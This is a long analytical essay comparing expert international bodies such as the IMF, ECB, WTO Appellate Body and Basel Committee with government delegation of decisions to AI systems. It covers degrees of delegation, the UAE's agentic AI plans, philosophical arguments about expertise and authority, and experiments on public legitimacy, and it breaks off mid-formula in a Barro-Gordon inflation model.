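# Supranational technocracy as a precedent for delegating governance to AI systems

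## Expert international bodies and AI systems as holders of delegated power

Technocracy is rule by people who claim authority through expertise rather than election. It is supranational when several states create an organisation whose unelected specialists make or strongly shape decisions that affect those states. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in payment difficulties, is the best-known such body, and the European Central Bank (ECB) is perhaps the most powerful. Some governments have also begun to delegate public decisions to AI systems. Nobody has long experience of doing so, but there is a century and a half of experience with expert international bodies, and how much of it applies to AI is an open question.

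Jan Eijking's *Beyond ‘Following the Experts’* traces international organisations' reliance on experts to the nineteenth century. The founders of the first modern international organisations had strong faith in engineers, medics, lawyers and economists, and saw science as a universal language on which states could agree. The Suez Canal Commission of 1855 brought engineering and geological knowledge to the canal project. According to Eijking, it also helped sideline awkward questions of land ownership and sovereignty, which stayed unresolved. The International Telegraph Union (1865) and the Universal Postal Union (1874) gave the practice a permanent form, which today's organisations inherited.

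The terms for describing such arrangements apply to a block of flats as well as to a central bank. Suppose thirty owners share a roof and none of them knows much about roofs. They appoint a surveyor to choose repairs and hire builders, spending up to £20,000 a year. The owners are the principal, because the decision was originally theirs. The surveyor is the agent, who acts for them. Passing the decision to her counts as delegation only while the owners can in principle overrule her. Her mandate is her task and its limits, which here are the roof alone and the £20,000 budget. The arrangement becomes technocratic when some owners would rather patch the roof for another winter but defer to the surveyor because she knows more about roofs than they do.

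### Four bodies and the force of their decisions

At the IMF, many delegations separate principal from agent. According to the IMF's *Governance Structure*, each member country appoints a governor, usually its finance minister or the head of its central bank, and the governors have delegated most of their powers to an Executive Board. Member countries, singly or in groups, elect the Board's 25 directors. The Board decides whether to lend and on what conditions, and a government that wants the money has to meet them. The Board also appoints the Managing Director, who heads the staff, for a renewable five-year term. According to the IMF, the Board works largely from papers that management and staff write. A voter in one of the 191 member countries is therefore about five delegations away from the economist who drafts the terms of a loan.

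The Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization (WTO) was designed as a standing court to hear appeals on points of law in trade disputes between states. Member governments appointed its seven members, who were specialists in law and international trade, by consensus for four-year terms, renewable once. The governments adopted each ruling automatically unless all of them, including the winner, agreed to reject it. A state that lost and did not comply could face WTO-authorised trade retaliation. The body lost the quorum to hear new appeals in December 2019, after the United States blocked appointments.

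The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision writes international standards for bank regulation. It has 45 members from 28 jurisdictions, all of them central banks or supervisory authorities (KNF, *International organizations*). Each member sends a senior official with the authority to commit the institution, and the officials decide by consensus. A group of central bank governors and heads of supervision oversees the Committee, approves its charter and appoints its chair. In that charter, the Basel Committee (2018) states that it has no formal supranational authority and that its decisions have no legal force.

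The ECB sets interest rates for the countries that use the euro and, since 2014, has supervised their largest banks directly. Its decisions take effect without a vote in any parliament. The leaders of the member states appoint the six members of its Executive Board for single terms of eight years. These six sit with the governors of the national central banks on the Governing Council, which decides on rates. The European treaties make price stability the bank's primary objective and forbid its officials to take instructions from any government. Governments accepted this largely to make their promise of low inflation hard to break and therefore credible.

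An expert body's decision can reach a state as a binding ruling, a condition on a loan, or a standard that the state adopts. The Appellate Body's reports were binding rulings, and the ECB's decisions are similarly binding, since a bank under its supervision has to comply or go to court.

Loan conditions formally leave governments more discretion. The IMF pays out most of its financing in instalments tied to policy steps, which the government sets out in a letter of intent. The government must take some of these steps, called "prior actions", before the Executive Board approves the financing or completes a review. Other conditions are numerical limits, for example on the fiscal balance or external borrowing, and a government that misses one needs a waiver from the Board. Reforms that are hard to quantify serve as benchmarks. Missing a benchmark requires no waiver, but the Board takes it into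 account when it assesses the whole programme. The IMF's examples of conditions range from a ceiling on the government wage bill to the reform of state-owned enterprises.

Whether borrowers choose these policies freely has long been disputed. The Fund assigns primary responsibility for selecting and designing them to the borrowing country, while Eijking writes of the IMF "imposing austerity on indebted nations". Both descriptions can be accurate, because a government may draft its own letter of intent and still have no tolerable alternative to signing it. The Fund, as the agent, can also extend the limits of its mandate by giving reasons. Its conditions normally stay within its core areas, such as monetary, fiscal and exchange rate policy, but guidance from the IMF's legal department allows conditions outside them, though these may need a more detailed explanation of why they are critical.

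Basel standards have the weakest legal status of all, but they have spread the furthest. Each jurisdiction adopts them through its own rule-making process. Committee members commit to applying the standards by a deadline and having their national rules reviewed, but this commitment is not a treaty obligation. Yet according to *Basel Committee on Banking Supervision in the Postcrisis International Governance*, states widely implement the standards, including states that have no seat on the Committee. An AI system that a government describes as merely advisory can likewise determine what happens in practice, even if its decisions have no legal force.

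### Four degrees of delegation to an AI system

In AI-run governance, an AI system's output settles a public decision, whether or not a human formally approves it. Most government use of AI probably does not go that far. Arrangements differ in what an official still has to do before the output takes effect, which is a useful way to sort them.

The lowest degree of delegation is advice, where an official consults the system, weighs its output with everything else and decides. United States Circuit Judge Kevin Newsom, for example, has used AI for a second opinion on the plain meaning of words in a statute (Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?*, 2025). The Cabinet of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) approved a "Cabinet AI Advisor" on 2 September 2026, according to the state news agency WAM (*Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting,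 sets out three messages*, 2026). Thirty-two specialised AI advisers assess the financial, economic, social and environmental impact of matters before the Cabinet and make recommendations.

With a default recommendation, the system proposes one outcome, and the official can depart from it with some effort or a reason. Border profiling is a likely example. Eduardo Albrecht, a political scientist, reports in The Global Observatory's *Political Machines* that the European border agency Frontex uses automated profiling tools to determine which travellers receive additional scrutiny. Presumably an officer can still let a flagged traveller through, but Albrecht does not describe how much discretion the officer keeps, so this classification is tentative.

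At a further level of delegation, the system produces the whole decision and a human only approves or refuses it. Schneier and Sanders mention a 2023 Brazilian law, the first that AI wrote entirely, which had no force until legislators passed it. The law illustrates this division of labour, though it was a single event and not a standing arrangement.

At the highest degree of delegation, a system's output takes effect without anyone signing off on it. Australia's Robodebt scheme came close to this with much cruder technology than today's AI. It used algorithms to identify and recover alleged welfare overpayments, and thousands of people received incorrect debt notices. The scheme ran for years before legal challenges exposed its flaws, and Albrecht puts the settlement at AU$1.8 billion. Albania has since given an AI system, Diella, the title of minister, though the title alone does not determine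 how much power is delegated to it.

How much power is delegated to an AI system depends on how people use its output. American health insurers use algorithms to review, approve and deny coverage, including for people on Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans. The same program could be used to advise or to decide. If a doctor reads the file and treats the algorithm's output as one opinion, the program is advisory. If a clerk confirms two hundred denials in a morning, a person formally signs off on each one, but the process is closer to automatic decision-making.

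This makes the UAE's larger plan difficult to classify. On 23 April 2026 the prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that within two years the government would move half of its sectors and services to agentic AI, meaning systems that pursue a goal through a series of actions with limited supervision. The official statement, the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, gives the purpose as "autonomous execution and decision-making". Taken literally, that phrase describes the highest degree of delegation across half a national government. In the same statement, however, the prime minister called AI an "executive partner to support decisions", which could mean that it would only give advice. He also said that the performance of ministers and directors general would depend partly on how fast they adopted the technology.

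The government began more modestly in May, launching its first four agents, for procurement, tax auditing, customer service and technical support. As described in the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum attends national retreat*, they mostly help staff. The procurement agent supports procurement teams, and the customer service agent finds information for the employee who answers the public. At an August workshop, an official, Huda Al Hashimi, summed up the approach as "Human leads, AI enables", according to *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026). By early September the first phase had produced a survey of government services, some training and a list of priorities. WAM's *Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development reviews Second Phase* (2026) shows that the ministries had not yet launched their own projects.

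The Cabinet approved a full strategy on 25 November, with softer wording for the target. According to WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026), half of government operations, services and procedures are to move to "models supported by Agentic AI". An office that consults a chatbot before each decision might meet that target. But the strategy also aims to cut the time that government operations take by at least half, and human review takes time. Officials whose ratings depend on speed may come to approve whatever the system proposes. Along with the AI Advisor, the Cabinet approved a less visible AI-supported system for issuing its own decisions. The WAM report mentions a "governed framework" but does not specify who approves what. On this evidence, the working parts of the plan are at or near the level of advice, and the April announcement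 describes an ambition.

Using AI to govern is different from governing AI, which means making rules for the people who build and use these systems, as the European Union does in its AI Act. The two are easy to confuse because expert international bodies appear in both. The UN General Assembly has appointed a 40-member scientific panel on AI (WAM, *UN General Assembly appoints Dr. Tuka Alhanai to Independent International Scientific Panel*, 2026), but its members are human experts who assess AI and do not delegate any decisions to it. Governments can also be active in governing AI but careless in using it to govern. The UN's Global Digital Compact of 2024 calls for transparency and human oversight of AI, but Albrecht points out that no specific provisions require transparency about the systems that governments themselves deploy.

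### The argument from precedent

The case for treating expert bodies as a warning about AI-run governance has four steps:

1. Expert international bodies gained power without election, by appeal to their expertise and to the value of commitments that governments cannot easily break.
2. This brought lock-in (the people who live under a policy can no longer change it at reasonable cost), weak accountability (no forum can make the decision-maker explain itself and face consequences) and backlash (organised opposition to the institution's authority or its officials, beyond any single decision).
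3. AI-run governance shares the features that caused these effects.
4. So people should expect similar effects from AI-run governance.

The first step is fairly well supported by the historical record, though it oversimplifies a little. Eijking shows that when the public has asked what entitles an international organisation to intervene, its civil servants have tended to restate their technical credentials. He adds that these organisations also select experts, use them strategically and sometimes disregard them. Power exercised in the name of expertise may therefore belong to whoever picks the experts, and power delegated to an AI system may likewise belong to whoever picks the model and writes its instructions.

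The second step is a causal claim, which is harder to establish. Eijking's examples of backlash include the disputes over economic shock therapy in Latin America and Asia, the 1999 protests against the WTO in Seattle, the Brexit campaign, and the attacks on the World Health Organization during the Covid-19 pandemic. The examples do not include the telegraph and postal unions, which grew from the same faith in experts. Unelected expertise therefore does not seem to be enough to provoke a backlash without some other condition, perhaps people who visibly lose out or a decision that voters regard as theirs to make.

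The argument therefore depends mostly on its third step. An argument from precedent works only if the new case shares the features that caused harm in the old one, and a general resemblance ("both are unelected, both are technical") does not establish that. The cases have to be compared feature by feature, and even a quick comparison gives mixed results. The ECB's mandate is hard to change because every member state would have to agree to amend the treaty that contains it. The UAE Cabinet adopted its AI strategy by its own decision and could presumably drop it the same way, so this source of lock-in is missing, although others may replace it once ministries have rebuilt their procedures around the software. The agent's work, however, may be harder to check when the agent is an AI system. An IMF director who doubts a staff paper can ask another economist to rework the figures, but a minister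 who receives recommendations around the clock from thirty-two AI advisers may have nobody who can check them at that pace.

The degree of delegation matters here too. If officials really weigh an AI system's advice and often reject it, the AI is not governing, so the third step does not apply and the precedent is of little use for understanding the arrangement. The argument does apply where officials approve nearly everything the system recommends, regardless of who formally holds authority. It could also succeed only in part. AI-run governance might share the causes of weak accountability but not the causes of backlash, and the precedent would then support a forecast of weak accountability but give no reason to expect backlash.

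## Expertise as a ground for the right to decide

The usual argument for giving power to experts, and now to AI systems, is that they get things right more often than voters and politicians do. This argument has three premises: some public questions have better and worse answers, experts find the better answers more often than other people, and whoever finds the better answers should decide. Together they imply that experts should decide. If an AI system outperforms the experts, the same reasoning implies that the AI system should decide instead.

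The philosopher David Estlund set out an argument of nearly this form in *Democratic Authority* (2008) to show where it fails. He granted that political decisions can be better or worse and that some people know better than others which are which, but he denied that this knowledge gives them authority. Most of the philosophical debate is about the step from knowledge to authority, but the first claim also needs defending, even though it looks uncontroversial. Central banking is a good test of that claim because its questions look about as technical as political questions get.

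### Value choices inside a technical mandate

Jens van 't Klooster argues in *The Ethics of Delegating Monetary Policy* (2020) that central bankers' usual account of their role is incomplete, because most mandates are too vague to fix the bank's goal. Central bankers often describe themselves as free to choose their instruments but not their goals. On that account, a parliament or a treaty sets the goal of stable prices, and the bank works out which interest rate will achieve it, which is a question with better and worse answers in a fairly plain sense.

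Japanese law, for example, requires the Bank of Japan to aim at price stability but gives no figure. The US Federal Reserve has to promote maximum employment, stable prices and moderate long-term interest rates, but has no guidance on what to do when these conflict. The ECB decided for itself in 1998 that price stability meant inflation below 2%, and in 2003 it changed the target to below, but close to, 2%. It announced both decisions by press release. Unusually, the UK government tells the Bank of England every year what price stability means.

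A central bank with a precise inflation target still has to decide how strictly to pursue it. When the pound fell after the Brexit vote, the Bank of England expected inflation to exceed its target. It chose not to raise interest rates, arguing that doing so would raise unemployment by 250,000. After reunification, by contrast, Germany's Bundesbank refused to let inflation rise, and a deep recession followed. Greater expertise can improve an economist's estimate of how many jobs a rate rise would destroy, but it can't determine how many the bank should sacrifice to keep prices stable.

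In a later handbook chapter, *Central Banks*, van 't Klooster (2025) traces the steps from a central bank's mandate to its market purchases. The bank turns the mandate into measurable objectives, picks a strategy, sets the interest rate or other target at regular meetings, and finally trades. He finds important choices at every step, even the trading. When the ECB bought company bonds to push down long-term interest rates, its national branches bought those of oil and gas firms in Spain and Italy and of car makers in Germany, but none from sustainable energy companies. The Bank of England's asset purchases raised the wealth of the poorest tenth of British households by an estimated £3,000 and that of the richest tenth by £350,000 on average. The figures in pounds may exaggerate the disparity, since the richest tenth owned far more to begin with, but someone still had to judge whether the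 policy was justified, without guidance from the mandate.

Public questions have better and worse answers once somebody has set the aims and ranked them. In most countries, central bankers have partly set their own aims.

An AI system with the Bank of Japan's mandate would run into the same gap. Its developers might fill it by choosing a number and a trade-off, or training might fill it in a way that nobody explicitly chose. Either way, the output would look like the solution to a technical problem, which would make the judgement it contained about jobs harder to notice.

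### The experts' record and how an AI system could earn one

Experts only have to be better than the alternative, so their record means little without a comparison. In monetary policy, neither central banks nor governments have a clearly better record. Van 't Klooster mentions the Reichsbank's part in German hyperinflation between the wars, but also the monetary policy that Margaret Thatcher pursued against the Bank of England, which by one estimate destroyed 15% of British industry and put 1.5 million workers out of a job. More recently, the ECB missed its own target for years, with euro area inflation below 1% from mid-2013 to November 2016. The IMF badly misjudged what austerity would do to Greece. Politicians might have done worse in each case. But the claim that experts find better answers needs separate evidence for each kind of question, beyond their professional titles.

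Experts may also share a blind spot. At 20 central banks in developed countries between 1950 and 2000, 95% of board members were men, and 47% had never held a job outside finance or bureaucracy. Those with a background in finance preferred higher interest rates than those with a background in government. Henrik Skaug Sætra's *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence* (2020) summarises Estlund's more general objection that giving more power to the educated gives more power to the social groups they come from, which may bring biases with them. Sætra discusses this under the heading "the technocrats are people, too" and suggests that it may count for less against a computer. An AI system, for example, has no prospect of a job at an investment bank. But he concedes that human faults often reappear in algorithms as bias and discrimination.

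It would be hard to show that an AI system made better policy than a committee. Sætra points to chess and Go, where AI systems beat every human, but these games have fixed rules and an undisputed winner, and a system can play millions of them. He also cites the "AI Economist", which designed tax policies that both raised productivity and reduced inequality, though only in a simulation. A real economy can't be rerun to compare policies, and the effects of a policy can take years to appear. According to one estimate that van 't Klooster cites, a rise of one percentage point in the Federal Reserve's target rate cuts industrial production by 4.3% over two years, while prices begin to fall only after those two years. A system that learned from such results would need years to observe each one, and a war or a pandemic might obscure the policy's effect.

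Superiority is therefore hard to demonstrate in macroeconomic policy, but much easier to demonstrate where results come quickly and often, such as in spotting errors in tax returns. AI has also improved greatly since Sætra wrote. Opponents of AI-run governance would be unwise to count on AI systems continuing to get things wrong, and it is more useful to ask what would follow if the systems stopped doing so.

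### Knowing better and being in charge

Estlund calls the inference from "she knows better" to "she is in charge" the expert/boss fallacy. A dietitian may know exactly what her neighbour ought to eat, but that does not give her the right to decide what he eats. On Estlund's view, power over people needs a justification that every reasonable point of view could accept. A claim to superior knowledge fails that test because reasonable people disagree about who the political experts are, even if some people really are experts.

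With an AI system, the dispute about who the experts are becomes a dispute about which system to use and how to test it. A finance ministry might choose a model because it forecasts growth well, and a citizen who cares more about housing could reasonably reply that this was the wrong test. People agree more easily when they all want the same thing from the system, such as an accurate flood warning. But a flood warning, unlike an evacuation order, leaves people to decide for themselves what to do.

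In *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989), Robert Dahl argued against the broader idea of "guardianship", or rule by a minority with special qualifications to govern, which goes back to Plato. Guardians would need to know what is good for the community, know how to achieve it, and be disposed to do so. Dahl thought that technical experts had, at most, part of the second qualification, because their knowledge is specialised, while important public decisions cross many fields and involve moral judgements and attitudes to risk. He also doubted that rulers would look after the interests of people who had no means of defending them. He accepted that a democracy can delegate lesser decisions to experts, provided that it keeps final control over the large ones. Van 't Klooster lists him among the opponents of taking deliberation away from the wider public.

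A capable AI system would partly answer these objections. It could combine knowledge from many fields, which no human specialist can, and so might be much better at working out how to achieve a given goal. It would be no better placed to judge what is good for the community when its members disagree. The system itself might have no interests that conflict with the public's, but the company that builds it and the officials who write its instructions do have interests, so Dahl's doubt about rulers' disposition applies to them.

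In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz made the best philosophical case for letting expertise ground authority, before Estlund raised his objection. Raz held that one person normally has authority over another if the second would better follow the reasons that already apply to him by treating the first one's instructions as binding than by relying on his own judgement. For example, a hiker who wants to eat wild mushrooms but cannot tell which are poisonous already has a reason not to poison himself, and he will act on it more successfully by obeying a knowledgeable guide than by inspecting each mushroom. The guide's knowledge therefore gives her a kind of authority over him, but only about mushrooms, and she would lose it if he knew more about them than she did. Raz later added that the account covers only matters on which getting the answer right is more important than deciding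 for oneself, so even a matchmaker with an excellent record has no authority to choose someone's husband.

Raz's test applies to one matter at a time, so it can help sort proposals to delegate decisions to AI. A system that calculates how much tax a person owes could pass, because she owes the money anyway and the system may be better at calculating the amount. Sætra's example of traffic lights and speed limits that adjust to conditions could also pass, since almost every driver wants to arrive quickly and safely. In both cases, people also need good grounds for believing that the system is reliable.

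Raz's account is much harder to apply to a national budget. A pensioner and a young builder have different reasons, and no single instruction helps both of them do what they already have reason to do. A defender of Raz can answer that they share a reason to support fair common arrangements, and that an authority can help them act on it by deciding what the arrangements are. This answer has some force, but the two may disagree about which arrangements are fair, and then an authority's claim to know is one more position in their dispute.

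More modestly, expertise can give an elected government a reason to delegate. In 1964 the economist Paul Samuelson told the US Congress that American life had no place for a central bank answerable only to its own discretion. Van 't Klooster thinks Samuelson's position would prohibit too much, including independent competition authorities and environmental commissions, and would stop voters from choosing delegation when they want it. He would allow an elected government to delegate even political choices if it can show citizens that better policy makes up for the loss of its own power to pursue its economic aims. The former central banker Paul Tucker, by contrast, thinks expertise justifies only advice.

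Van 't Klooster himself concludes that central bank independence in its present form fails his test, because since 2008 the banks have acquired instruments and goals that nobody foresaw when their mandates were written. A parliament trying to meet the same test for an AI system would have to say which policies it was handing over, how the system would improve on officials, and why anyone should believe that it would. The system's right to decide would then come from the parliament, and its expertise would be one of the parliament's reasons for granting that right. Only elected governments can use this justification, so the UAE's plans cannot rely on it.

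### Two budgets and a perfect forecast

Doubts about accuracy can distract here, so this example removes them. In a hypothetical country with four million households, the government is choosing between two budgets. An AI system forecasts what the country will be like in ten years under each budget. The forecasts are perfect, and everybody knows it.

Under the growth budget, average household income will be £42,000 a year and 1.2 million people will live in poverty. Under the poverty budget, average household income will be £40,000 and 800,000 people will be in poverty. The growth budget therefore yields an average of £2,000 more for each of four million households, or £8 billion a year, and leaves 400,000 more people in poverty. That is £20,000 a year in extra income for each additional person in poverty.

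The two budgets tie at that figure. Anyone willing to give up more than £20,000 a year of national household income to keep one person out of poverty should choose the poverty budget, and anyone who would give up less should choose the growth budget. The government can work out this threshold from the forecast, but not which side of it to take. If the government instructs the system to choose, someone first has to enter a value, and the same system, with the same accuracy, will choose the growth budget at £15,000 and the poverty budget at £25,000.

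Even the £20,000 depends on earlier choices. Somebody decided which income counts as poverty and which year to look at. Moving the poverty threshold would change the 400,000, and a year other than year ten might have favoured the other budget. The average also doesn't show who receives the extra £2,000.

An AI system could forecast what citizens would choose, and the government might learn something from the result. But the government would have to decide whether to forecast what people want today, what they would want after a month of debate, or what they will be glad of in ten years, and these may well differ. It would also have to decide whether a forecast of a vote may replace the vote, since even an accurate forecast would not answer a citizen's objection that nobody asked her.

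The forecasts would still help public debate a lot. If they showed that a third budget would lead to lower incomes and more poverty than the other two, the government could drop it at once. A minister could no longer promise that the growth budget would also do most for the poor. With luck, the system might find a budget that did better than both on income and poverty, as the AI Economist did against its simulated alternatives, and there would be less to argue about. *Equity-Preserving Public Health Resource Allocation Using Multi-Objective Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a paper on health spending in Thailand, recommends that systems display trade-offs for people to discuss instead of merging competing values into one score. It also warns that better technical performance does not by itself make a system legitimate.

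### Danaher's threat of algocracy

In *The threat of algocracy*, John Danaher (2016) raised a different worry, which would remain even if everyone agreed about the aims. He uses "algocracy" as a neutral term for rule by algorithms, like "democracy", and thinks such systems can have many good qualities. He modelled his argument on Estlund's discussion of "epistocracy", or rule by those who know. Estlund's concern was that if some people know better, there will always be a temptation to put them in charge, and Danaher argues that governments face the same temptation with algorithms.

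Danaher argued that a legitimate way of making public decisions must produce good results and also let the people subject to it take part and understand the reasons for what it decides. Algorithms, he argued, can improve the results while making the process too opaque for people to follow. The more a government relies on them, the less room it leaves for participation, so its decisions may lose legitimacy even as they get better. He considered resistance, which means keeping algorithms out of public decisions, and accommodation, which means letting them in while finding ways for people to stay involved. He expected neither to succeed without endangering other things that people value about making decisions together.

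Volkov (2025) argues in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, a reply to Danaher, that opacity destroys legitimacy only when it leads to a further wrong, the violation of a duty to the public or of a right the public has. For instance, if an official hides her reasons for refusing a building permit, the applicant cannot challenge them. Volkov then argues that algorithmic decision-makers do not seem to be subject to these duties in the relevant sense, so standards designed for human government apply to them with less force. Anyone who thinks algocracy is illegitimate would have to find new grounds.

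Volkov is probably right that opacity matters mostly because of how it affects people, but the second half of his argument is less convincing. The applicant has a right to a reason from the planning authority, and buying software does not remove the authority's duty to give one. If the authority cannot explain the refusal, it has wronged her, whether or not the software owes anyone anything. Part of the problem is that people often use "legitimacy" to cover several complaints at once. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) observes that critics of automated decisions tend to invoke the word without engaging with the political philosophy behind it.

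### Sætra's defence of an AI technocracy

Sætra takes the other side, at least for the sake of argument. He imagines a society that has discovered a "magical decision box" of unknown origin, and asks whether the society should use it. People give the box goals and constraints, and it returns policies. In rigorous tests, it has significantly outperformed human experts and made no major errors so far, but nobody can work out how it reasons.

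Sætra's case for delegating policy decisions to AI has three premises. The first is that a society should judge policies by its own fundamental moral values, and that finding those values is the first purpose of politics. The second is that it should carry out the policies that are best by that standard. The third is that AI is better than people at finding and enacting those policies in certain areas, including science, engineering and complex economic issues. Sætra did not believe that the AI of 2020 could do this, and he says that his argument is void until some AI can. He also leaves the goals of society to politics rather than to AI.

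Sætra then considers five objections. One is that people are political animals, as Aristotle thought, and need to take part in politics to live well. Sætra replies that Aristotle can also be read as ranking the philosopher's life above the statesman's. He adds that few people take much part in politics today, and that it is unclear what they would lose if a computer replaced a bureaucrat.

The legitimacy objection is that people will not accept a government in which they have no part. Sætra answers that everyone would be equally free to debate the direction of society and equally excluded from working out the policies. Debates about basic values might even be easier to join than debates about tax law. He adds that on some views, such as Hobbes's, legitimacy does not come from participation. He also cites WeBuildAI, a project in which the people affected helped design an algorithm for distributing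 donated food. The service became more efficient, and people thought it fairer.

A third objection is that computers lack morality and so should not make decisions about people's wellbeing. Sætra points out that they already make such decisions, in self-driving cars and in bail cases. He adds that a machine incapable of morality is also incapable of corruption, and that politicians do not have to pass a morality test. The remaining objections are that people could not understand the system's decisions and that it would be hard to hold anyone accountable for them. Sætra responds largely by adding conditions to his proposal. The society would need mechanisms of control and backup, and people would have to keep control of its direction and fundamental goals.

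The observation that computers already make morally serious decisions shows that it would be inconsistent to object only to new uses, but it leaves open whether the existing ones are acceptable. Sætra himself notes that condemning his technocracy would mean condemning much current practice. The claim that everyone would be equally excluded from policy does not help much, because the subjects of an absolute monarch are also equally excluded.

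His proposal depends most on people choosing the values and the box choosing the policies. The two budgets show how difficult this division of labour is to maintain. A public debate about fundamental values might well conclude that growth and poverty both matter, but it would be unlikely to produce a figure of £20,000, or any of the thousands of similar figures that a real government's decisions imply. Citizens would either have to set them all, and so do most of the work of politics again, or leave them to the box or its designers, much as the ECB chose its own inflation target. Sætra accepts that technical issues are also political, so it is odd that so much of his defence relies on separating the two. He has since sounded more cautious. In an interview for Pondering AI's *The Problem of Democracy with Henrik Skaug Sætra*, he said that some technocracy is always present in a democracy but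 that "we should be wary of trying to go all out".

### Three kinds of legitimacy

Fritz Scharpf, a political scientist who has studied the European Union, distinguished between input legitimacy, which an institution gains by responding to citizens who take part in politics, and output legitimacy, which it gains by solving their problems. Vivien Schmidt, who has also studied the EU, added throughput legitimacy, which depends on whether the procedure in between is fair, open and accountable. For the ECB, input legitimacy would depend on whether voters have any influence on interest rates, throughput legitimacy on whether the bank explains its decisions and answers questions about them, and output legitimacy on whether prices stay stable.

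The argument from expertise rests almost entirely on output legitimacy. This is a natural strategy for an institution with weak input legitimacy, and scholars have often described the EU as relying on it. But output legitimacy depends on some agreement about which results are good. Where people agree, as they more or less do about clean drinking water, an expert body can earn a lot of acceptance by delivering those results. In the country with two budgets, each camp would see the other's success as a failure.

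All three terms can describe either a standard institutions should meet or an attitude people hold. The experiments below measure the attitude.

### What people accept in experiments

In April 2019, Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich ran an early experiment, published in 2020, on how people see AI in high-level political decisions. They gave 572 members of a German volunteer panel a short text about how the EU sets its annual budget. In one version politicians decided alone, in another an AI system decided alone, and in a hybrid version the AI made proposals and politicians passed them. Respondents then rated the process on five-point scales. The researchers had expected AI to score worse on input and throughput legitimacy but better on output legitimacy.

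AI alone did worse than politicians on every measure, including output. The hybrid did worse than politicians only on input. Politicians averaged just 1.90 out of 5 on input, so respondents preferred a process in which they felt they had almost no say to one in which they felt they had even less. The text described an AI system that would use all available data to deliver "optimal results", but gave no criteria for what was optimal. Respondents had good reason to be suspicious of that, because a budget requires choosing between competing priorities.

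A successor study, *With AI through the energy crisis?* (Lünich, Roth and Starke, 2026), reports an experiment conducted during Germany's energy crisis in the summer of 2022, with 1,205 Germans selected to match the population in age, gender and education. The decision this time was where to build wind turbines. In the AI-supported version, a system proposed sites using technical data and information about local acceptance, and the regional authority approved them. In the human version, a citizens' council preselected the sites and the same authority approved them. No version had AI decide alone.

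The table shows how much each arrangement with AI differed from the human arrangement in the same experiment, in points on the five-point scale. A minus sign means the arrangement with AI scored lower, and "n.s." marks differences the researchers could not distinguish from chance. Both experiments used two measures of output legitimacy: whether respondents thought the process would achieve its goals and whether they accepted the decision.

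| | EU budget: AI decides alone | EU budget: AI proposes, politicians decide | Wind turbines: AI proposes, officials decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | −0.49 | −0.26 | −0.23 |
| Throughput | −0.35 | −0.07 (n.s.) | −0.01 (n.s.) |
| Output: achieving goals | −0.22 | −0.08 (n.s.) | +0.01 (n.s.) |
| Output: accepting the decision | −0.35 | +0.03 (n.s.) | −0.06 (n.s.) |

The input gap in the later study is small (0.12, standardised), and AI may not have caused it. A citizens' council is an unusually participatory way to choose a building site, and Lünich and colleagues say the gap might shrink if they compared AI with ordinary planning procedures. The finding of no throughput gap is fairly reliable. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.09 points in favour of the AI-supported version to 0.11 points against it, which rules out a large difference.

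Half of the respondents also read a statement by the German economics minister that presented energy as a weapon and renewables as a matter of security. Expert rule tends to flourish in emergencies, so the statement might have made them more willing to accept AI. It had no detectable effect, but many respondents probably already saw energy as a security issue because Russia's war was in the news.

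People seem to have judged the decision mainly by whether they wanted wind turbines. In the study's fullest statistical model, attitudes to wind power had a standardised association of 0.63 with acceptance of the decision, compared with 0.02 for the type of decision-making. This may help to explain why respondents were so relaxed about AI in the experiment, when only about 15% of Germans in a separate representative survey favoured using it in political decisions. That survey asked about AI in politics in general, while the experiment asked about a concrete project with a human authority in charge.

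Human approval may involve little review in practice. *Political ideology shapes support for the use of AI in policy-making* mentions a Polish system that recommends how to allocate resources to maximise employment. Clerks are supposed to review its recommendations but question fewer than 1% of them. Respondents who approved of AI proposals with human approval may have pictured an official who studies each site. If the official behaved like the Polish clerks, the arrangement would be closer to the one in which AI decides alone, which respondents in the EU budget experiment clearly liked least.

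Even a well-informed respondent's approval would not amount to a right to rule. People can accept an arrangement because they know of no alternative or because someone has misled them, and they can reject one that treats them fairly. One person's acceptance also does not bind another. About half of Germans accept onshore wind farms in general, but only 35% accept them within 500 metres of their homes. A national average mostly reflects the views of people who will never live beside the turbines, and those who will can still ask who gave the system, or the authority that relied on it, the right to choose the site. A fairness rating of 3.1 out of 5 does not answer that question, but a planning law that an elected parliament passed and the next one can repeal answers it at least in part.

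## Binding governments through rules and models

Paul Tucker, a former central banker, thinks expertise justifies only advice, since an agency could publish its recommendations and leave a minister to decide. In The Regulatory Review's *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy*, he argues that the best justification for insulating an agency from politicians' day-to-day control is credible commitment, a promise that others believe because breaking it has become difficult or damaging. A minister facing an election may be tempted to abandon a promise of low inflation. Central bankers are less tempted because their jobs are secure and their reputations depend on keeping that promise.

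Tucker attaches conditions to this argument. The objective needs wide support, the legislature has to state it clearly enough for the public to monitor, and the agency should not make big choices about distribution or basic values. Without such limits, the argument would justify far too much delegation, because every part of government has trouble keeping promises.

The argument from commitment avoids most objections to rule by experts because it does not require the agent to know better than anyone else. It also seems to suit AI systems, since they never stand for election. But the argument depends partly on the agency being hard to overrule, while delegation requires that the principal can still overrule the agent. A simple model of inflation can quantify this conflict.

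### The temptation to surprise

In *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott illustrated the underlying problem with the example of houses on a flood plain. Suppose a government would prefer that nobody built there and announces that it will never pay for flood defences. People don't believe the announcement, because they know that once the houses exist, the government will want to protect them. They build anyway, and the government pays for the defences. Kydland and Prescott argued that monetary policy has the same problem.

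The version in Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, is short enough to work through. In simplified form, society's loss in a given year is

½π² − b(π − πᵉ),

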